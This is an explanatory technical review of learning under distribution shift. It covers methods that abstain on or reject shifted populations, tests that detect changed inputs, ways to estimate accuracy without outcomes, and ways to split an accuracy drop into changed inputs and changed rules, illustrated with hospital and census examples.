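### Accepting or rejecting the whole population

Rejectron has to find the rule that makes the fewest errors on data with arbitrary labels. This is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of rules, so no known algorithm is always fast. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole target population. With high probability, the learner must have low error on the target if it accepts, and it must accept if the source and target inputs have the same distribution.

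One of their algorithms compares the moments of the source and target populations, such as the average of each input and the average product of each pair of inputs. If any moment differs too much, the algorithm rejects the target. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source and predicts from the polynomial's sign. When the moments match, any polynomial of low enough degree has nearly the same average in both populations, so the method works for rules that such polynomials can bound closely from above and below.

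A learner of this kind may reject the target in the two-group example, even though 30% of the target belongs to the familiar group A. The first algorithms could also reject a population because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) presents versions that accept small shifts. It also gives the first PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, for source inputs with a standard distribution such as the normal. These learners remove groups of target cases that make the average square of some polynomial much larger in the target than in the source.

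Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) extended fast PQ learning to more kinds of rule in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. One kind is a list of alternatives, such as "fever and cough, or low oxygen". The result for these rules applies to yes-or-no inputs that are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, a condition few hospital datasets meet.

Some assumption of this sort seems unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if nothing is known about the source distribution, rejecting whole populations is computationally as hard as refusing single cases. A learner that rejects a population has found a difference between source and target, which gives a weak test of where each case came from. Repeating this within smaller regions eventually isolates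 regions made up almost entirely of target cases, which a PQ learner can refuse. The result implies that even linear rules are at least as hard to learn in this setting as a class for which no fast algorithm has been found in decades.

### Stopping partway through a task

A self-driving car makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it encounters next. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel and colleagues extend PQ learning to systems that copy an expert. Their learner might have full recordings of human drivers in one city, including the steering, but only dashcam footage from another. It must rarely stop in the first city, and in the second its driving must be little worse than the expert's until it stops.

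The number of demonstrations needed to apply Rejectron separately at every step would grow with the square of the number of steps. The SeqRejectron algorithm instead picks one policy and a small set of others, called validators, all of which fit the demonstrations. The car follows the first policy until a validator disagrees with it, then stops.

A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. If 99 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over policies that fit the demonstrations, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the car's policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 100. A result from game theory then implies that a single way of drawing validators works against every policy that fits, including the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length of the journey if the expert always acts the same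 way in the same situation, the total possible penalty for a journey is fixed, and one policy applies at every step.

Because stopping on a motorway can be dangerous, Goel and colleagues also consider handing control to the expert. They bound the extra loss over the whole journey, including any trouble the car caused before the handover. Experts who sometimes choose at random are harder to copy, and guaranteeing an error of ε then takes at least on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations.

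### Certifying an answer rate as well

PQ learning does not guarantee that a model will answer often on the target population. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who needs the model to answer at least a share β of target cases, with at most a share α of those answers wrong. Their procedure either certifies a confidence threshold that meets both requirements or refuses to certify any.

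Sometimes no threshold can meet both the required error rate and the required answer rate. In the two-group target, the model errs on 5% of A and 20% of B. If it answers for everyone in A and for randomly chosen members of B who make up 15% of the whole population, it answers 45% of cases with a 10% error rate. Answering more cases from B would push the error rate above 10%. An operator who wants to answer 60% of cases at that error rate therefore needs a better model, and more calibration data would not help.

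To check that the error rate among answered target cases is at most α, the procedure scores each wrong answer on a source case as 1 − α and each right answer as −α, then multiplies the score by the case's importance weight. The error rate meets the limit exactly when the true average of these weighted scores is at or below zero, so the procedure requires a cautious upper estimate of that average to be below zero. It uses unlabelled target cases to compute a cautious lower estimate of the answer rate.

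This requires overlap, with a known upper limit on the weights. But Liu and colleagues prove that such a limit is not enough. If nothing else is known about the weights, some populations meet both requirements by a clear margin, yet no valid procedure can reliably certify them, however much data it uses. Their practical version assumes that the weights are constant within groups fixed in advance, such as age bands, and estimates one weight per group.

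The procedure certified thresholds in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it had the exact weights, and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates was wrong. In one setting, it needed about 16,000 cases to certify every time with the exact weights, and about a million with estimated weights. A method that allowed no margin for error in its estimates issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but was wrong too often in 662 of them.

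They also tested two language models on questions about news articles, using questions about Wikipedia passages as the source. They required a 60% answer rate and at most 10% wrong answers. The procedure refused to issue a certificate in all 2,000 runs. This was correct, because the outcomes later showed that the models could have answered only about 5% and 21% of the questions at that error rate. However, the procedure also refused in hundreds of simulated settings where exact weights would have allowed a certificate, so a refusal is weak evidence that the requirements are impossible to meet.

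### What can developers use now?

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that some rule in a known class is always right. Two intensive-care patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no rule is right about every patient. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule is wrong on a share η of each population, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on the target population and its refusal rate on the source population are both below √(η/8). If η is 8%, this limit is 10%.

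Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow imperfect rules, but the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose the best rule errs on 1% of each population and the learner may refuse 10% of the source. The bound on target errors is then 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1 = 21%, plus sampling error. Developers cannot check whether 1% is realistic for the target without target outcomes. Random noise is less harmful, since Rejectron can tolerate it if each outcome is more likely than not to follow the rule, but the number of extra source cases needed grows with the square of n.

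A more flexible class is more likely to contain a good rule, but it also contains more rules that fit the source and disagree on the target. With a million cases and a VC dimension of 10,000, which many neural networks exceed, ε* is above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only once developers have enough target cases, so it does not protect a new clinic's first patients. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter that must answer immediately could still check its decisions once a day and flag the doubtful ones. An algorithm from Klivans, Patel and colleagues needs no target data when the rule is linear and the learner can obtain the outcome for any input it chooses, and it is fast for any source distribution. That second condition cannot be met when predicting deaths, because nobody can find out whether an invented patient would have died, although an expert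 might be able to label an invented image.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) offers a practical option, the Slice-and-Dice algorithm. It trains an ordinary classifier and splits the cases by its prediction. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to distinguish target cases from source cases, with a heavy penalty for flagging source cases, and abstains on any case they flag.

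Without the split, some differences between the source and the target can't be detected. Suppose the possible rules are straight lines through the centre of a circle. The source has cases at the north and south points, and the target also has cases at the east and west points. Each line puts opposite points on opposite sides, so none can separate east and west from north and south. After the split, one part might contain only north and east, which a line can separate.

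Kalai and Kanade say developers could build this from standard classifiers. The formal guarantee would then no longer hold, because a standard classifier may miss a real difference. It may also flag a harmless one. Developers can measure the refusal rate on held-out source cases, but they need some target outcomes to measure the error.

They could also use Rejectron's search to improve a deep ensemble, which otherwise relies on random starting weights to make its networks disagree. They could train a second network to match the first on source cases and contradict it on target cases, then refuse the target cases where the two disagree. A very flexible network might contradict the first almost everywhere, so they would have to check how often the two also disagree on source cases that neither was trained on.

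## How can anyone tell that the population has changed, and in what way?

Reweighting and PQ learning both assume that the inputs have changed but the rule linking them to outcomes has not. Before relying on either, developers need to know whether the inputs have changed, whether the rule has changed, and whether the model has become less accurate. Without outcomes from the new population, they can tell only whether the inputs have changed.

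### Same inputs, different outcomes

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 10% of patients have a shadow. Of those patients, 80% have pneumonia, compared with 2% of everyone else, so the model is wrong for 3.8% of patients. At a second hospital, 20% of patients have a shadow. If pneumonia is as common in each group as at the first hospital, the model is wrong for 5.6% of patients. But suppose many of the second hospital's patients worked in a mine, and their scarred lungs also show a shadow. If only 30% of patients with a shadow have pneumonia, and still 2% of everyone else, the model is wrong for 15.6% of patients.

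The X-rays are the same in both versions of the second hospital, so no test of the X-rays can show which version is true. The rule can also change while the inputs stay the same, as when hospitals began to record COVID-19 separately from pneumonia. A test of the inputs would not detect that change.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) write in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without outcomes. More precisely, unlabelled cases can show that the inputs have changed, but not that the rule relating inputs to outcomes has stayed the same.

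A change in the inputs may also be harmless. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, blacked out the corners of images of handwritten digits. A network trained on the original images was still nearly 100% accurate, probably because the corners rarely contain anything.

### Tests for changed inputs

A two-sample test calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both samples came from the same population. For a single input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each sample at or below every age and uses the largest gap. If 40% of the original patients and 65% of the new ones are under 60, the gap is at least 0.25. If the original sample is very large, a gap of 0.25 is significant at the 5% level with 50 new patients, where the threshold is about 0.19, but not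 with 10, where it is about 0.41.

An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so researchers first reduce it to a few features. Black box shift detection, which builds on the work of Lipton and colleagues, tests whether the classifier's output probabilities have changed. Ginsberg and colleagues cite a study in which this method detected changes such as cropping and rotation from about 200 images. It misses any shift that leaves the mix of outputs unchanged, as might happen if a network trained on adults gave children's X-rays the same mix of probabilities as adults' X-rays.

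Developers can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as they do to estimate importance weights, and test it on cases it has not seen. If the populations are identical, it will be right about half the time. With 100 held-out cases, half from each population, 59 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level. This test can find differences in how inputs combine, but it uses some of the new cases for training. It would also flag harmless differences, such as the blacked-out corners.

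### Models that try to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues designed their test, Detectron, to respond to shifts that could affect a model's predictions. It uses Rejectron's search for disagreement to judge a whole population instead of single cases.

The test starts with the classifier already in use and a small set of n unlabelled new cases. It trains another classifier of the same type to stay correct on the old data but disagree with the first on the new cases. Each disagreement on a new case counts 1/(n + 1), and each correct answer on an old case counts 1, so disagreeing on all the new cases counts less than getting one more old case right. The test trains up to five such classifiers one after another, each to disagree on the new cases where every earlier one still agreed with the original.

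If the new cases resemble the old ones, the old data largely determine their predictions, so the classifiers can disagree on few of them. To measure how much disagreement is normal, the test repeats the procedure 100 times on fresh cases from the old population. It reports a shift if the classifiers disagree more on the new cases than in 95% of those runs. A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions instead of counting disagreements.

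The table shows how often each test detected three real shifts with 10, 20 and 50 new cases, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The shifts were a new collection of everyday photographs like those in CIFAR-10, tissue slides from a different hospital, and heart patients from Switzerland and California instead of Cleveland and Hungary.

| Test | Photographs | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
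| Classifier's outputs | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 15%, 51%, 98% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |

Detectron's advantage was largest with very few cases. On the heart patients, the old-or-new classifier matched it with 40 cases, and several other methods did with 100. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) also favors Detectron for samples smaller than 100.

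All three shifts made the models less accurate, so these figures do not show how often Detectron leaves a harmless shift unflagged. Its behaviour also depends on the type of classifier. If the true boundary between classes is curved but the classifiers can learn only straight ones, they may be unable to disagree even on cases far from the training data, and the test then fails to detect the shift. Very flexible classifiers can eventually disagree with the original on every case, including those similar to the training data, so training has to stop early.

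Detectron cannot detect a changed rule either, and the heart data may contain one. Ginsberg reports that each of the nine inputs had a similar distribution in the old and new patients, but a simple network's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42. The network therefore tended to give higher risks to healthy patients than to sick ones. That can happen under covariate shift, but one would also expect it if some inputs meant something different in the new hospitals.

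### Predicting accuracy without outcomes

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on the new population from unlabelled cases. The simplest uses the model's average confidence, which is often too high under shift.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed a threshold method that doesn't need calibrated confidence. If the model errs on 16% of source cases, the developers find the confidence level below which 16% of source cases fall. If 30% of target cases fall below that threshold, they predict a 30% error rate for the target. The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate in the target population. That assumption fails in the earlier example of 100 predictions, where the error rate rose from 16% in the source to 34% in the target. Because both had the same mix of confidence levels, the method would have predicted 16% for both.

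Other methods compare the predictions of several models. If two models disagree on 20% of yes-or-no cases, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. The total is higher if the models also make some of the same mistakes.

Baek and colleagues, also in 2022, used agreement between networks to estimate accuracy itself. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of source cases and 80% of target cases, while a weaker pair agrees on 80% and 60%. Both pairs lie on the line "target = 2 × source − 100%". If accuracy follows the same line, a network that is 85% accurate on the source will be 70% accurate on the target. The method therefore assumes that the accuracies of different models fall on the same line as the agreement rates.

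That assumption can fail when the rule changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared thousands of models on pairs of populations. When they changed only the mix of ages, accuracy on the source population explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the target population. It explained 19% when they moved income-prediction models from California to Puerto Rico, and 4% when they moved models of traffic accident severity from California to Oregon.

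Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. But they pooled 15 prediction tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in both populations, which can itself produce a correlation. The most accurate model on the source may therefore not be the most accurate on a particular target.

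None of these methods can distinguish between the two versions of the miners' hospital, where the true errors are 5.6% and 15.6%. Confidence and agreement depend only on the inputs, so any estimate based on them would be the same for both versions.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

With outcomes from both populations, researchers can estimate how much of a drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed rule. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the rules only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations. They define a shared population with density proportional to

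p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

and move from the source to the target in three steps. They change the inputs from the source mix to the shared mix, then switch from the source rule to the target rule, then change the inputs from the shared mix to the target mix.

In the two-group example, the shared population is 72% A and 28% B. Suppose the rule has changed for B, so that the model errs on 20% of B in the source but 30% in the target. The overall error then rises 16 points, from 6.5% to 22.5%. The three steps add 2.7, 2.8 and 10.5 points, and the method attributes the second, 18% of the rise, to the changed rule.

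Another common method changes all the inputs first and then the rule. The change in inputs raises the error from 6.5% to 15.5%, and the changed rule adds another 7 points, or 44% of the total rise. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the changed rule affects only B, which is much more common in the target than in the shared population. If B were missing from the source, Cai and colleagues' method would attribute B's errors entirely to the inputs, since the source would have no rule for B to compare with the target's.

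The split can help developers choose a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from census data in which people aged 25 or under were overrepresented. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to changed inputs, and reweighting the data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, there were no records of older people to weight more heavily, but training on new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

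A small average drop in accuracy can also hide a much larger drop in a subgroup. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. If the whole drop fell on a tenth of the patients, accuracy for those patients would be 20 points lower. The paper's method, SHIFT, tests whether changed inputs, or a changed rule linking inputs to outcomes, has harmed any subgroup above a chosen size by more than a chosen amount. It then looks for a few variables that could explain the harm and keeps those it cannot rule out. With little data it can rule out very few, so the variables it keeps are only possible explanations.

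### Are real shifts covariate shifts?

Liu and colleagues used Cai and colleagues' method to build WhyShift, a benchmark of shifts in tabular data. They examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of the pairs (80% according to their introduction), a changed rule accounted for more than half of the drop. The table shows the seven examples they selected.

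| Predicting | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Length of taxi rides | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Severity of accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
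| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift themselves, because they found so few natural examples in which the inputs were mainly responsible.

Changed rules are still the most common kind of shift in a 2025 revision of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, which covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, reach the same conclusion from 7,650 pairs in three census datasets, and say that changed inputs dominate in images. However, the three studies share several researchers and much of their data, so they are not independent. Most of the pairs also compare different places in economic and traffic data, where local laws,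 prices and customs affect the outcome but are not among the inputs.

TableShift covers more varied tasks, including hospital readmission, sepsis, credit and education. The drop in accuracy ranged from about 1 point, for predicting income in a new region, to 34 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy tended to drop more when the outcome rate changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), but the drops had no clear relation to their measures of changed inputs or changed rules. Either changed inputs or changed rules could alter the outcome rate.

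They also report an exploratory finding that seems to conflict with WhyShift. The change in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the change in the inputs, which they take as a hint that covariate shift drives the remaining drops. This is weak evidence, because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs and would change with them whether or not the rule had changed.

A newer method measures change in the rule linking inputs to outcomes without relying on one model's errors. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to guess which population a case came from. One uses only the case's inputs, and the other also uses its outcome. If the outcome improves the guesses, the rule has changed. The difference between the two classifiers' average losses measures the change. If the populations have the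 same inputs and noiseless outcomes, and their rules disagree on 30% of cases, the difference is 0.3 bits.

Oda tested this on 202 pairs of datasets with known shifts, and it separated changed rules from changed inputs perfectly. A common alternative, training a model on each population and testing it on the other, often confused the two kinds of change. In one experiment, the alternative's score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs moved apart, although the rule stayed the same.

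The method works only if the inputs of the two populations overlap. Identifying which population a case came from takes at most 1 bit of information, so if the inputs already supply 0.95 bits, the outcome can add at most 0.05. If the inputs don't overlap at all, the score is zero whether or not the rule linking inputs to outcomes has changed. Oda therefore recommends treating a low score as inconclusive when the inputs differ greatly.

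### How a missing variable changes the diagnosis

As the earlier example of age and coughs showed, a missing variable can turn a change in the inputs into a changed rule. Let c be a variable missing from the inputs. The rule the model learns is then an average over c:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x)

A change in p(c | x) changes p(y | x), even if p(y | x, c) is the same everywhere. The census studies contain real cases of this.

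Cai and colleagues trained a model on West Virginians, without data on education, to predict who has a job. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the model's inputs relate to employment. Retraining the model on West Virginian data that included education raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

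In WhyShift, adding English proficiency to the inputs reduced the performance drop between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference between California and South Dakota, so the missing variable can differ by target. Adding a variable also helps only if the source covers the values it takes in the target. If everyone in California had spoken fluent English, adding proficiency would have turned a changed rule into a covariate shift without overlap.

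Discarding information can make a change in the inputs appear as a change in the rule linking inputs to labels. Cai and colleagues examined a network that classified satellite images using features trained to look alike in the source and target populations. Compared with an ordinary network, less of its drop in accuracy came from changed inputs, but much more came from a changed rule, and it was no more accurate on the target.

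### What this means for comparing demographic groups

A gap in accuracy between two groups may come from the mix of cases in each group. Suppose a model errs on 5% of clear cases and 50% of borderline ones, and no model could do better with the same inputs. If 10% of one group and 40% of the other are borderline, the error rates are 9.5% and 23%, even though inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in both groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that under covariate shift between groups, even the best possible model generally performs differently on each. Retraining such a model or giving it each person's group would not help, though better measurements might.

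They also suggest comparing the groups after weighting them to have the same mix of inputs. In the example, both error rates would then be 9.5%. If a gap remains after correct weighting, either the same inputs go with different outcomes in the two groups, perhaps because of an unmeasured variable, or the model treats the groups differently. In the first case, a model that is given each person's group can be more accurate.

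It is unclear how often this happens. On five standard datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. The model did nearly as well as the best model for the smaller group, so the rule seems to have carried over far better than it did between places. But Pfohl and colleagues warn that if the data do not represent the people the model is for, neither the plain comparison nor the weighted one is reliable without assumptions about how people entered the data.

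### What a few outcomes add

Even a small random sample of outcomes from the new population can reveal a large drop in accuracy, whatever caused it. Suppose a hospital checks 50 new patients and raises an alarm if the model is wrong about 10 or more. The chance of an alarm is about 2% if the model is still 90% accurate, and 96% if its accuracy has fallen to 70%. A small sample is much less useful for measuring accuracy precisely. With 20 patients and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is nine percentage points.

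Unlabelled cases can reduce that error. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes the scores several classifiers give each case and models how those scores are distributed within each class. The unlabelled cases show the shape of the distributions, and the labelled cases help show which distribution belongs to which class. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five tasks, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. Both sets of cases came from the same population, so a hospital would need outcomes for 20 of its own patients and could not substitute old outcomes from elsewhere.

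New outcomes can also improve the model. Liu and colleagues added labelled data from 250 Puerto Ricans to the Californian training data. This helped more when they chose people from the part of the population where the two rules differed most, such as graduates in business and education, than when they chose people at random. But finding that part already required labelled data from Puerto Rico.

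The main drawback of using outcomes to detect a change is the delay. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days must wait 30 days to learn whether it was right, while Detectron can run as soon as ten patients have arrived. An alarm from the inputs is therefore a good reason to start collecting outcomes early. Since the rule linking inputs to outcomes can change without affecting the inputs, the hospital should also check some outcomes when there is no alarm.
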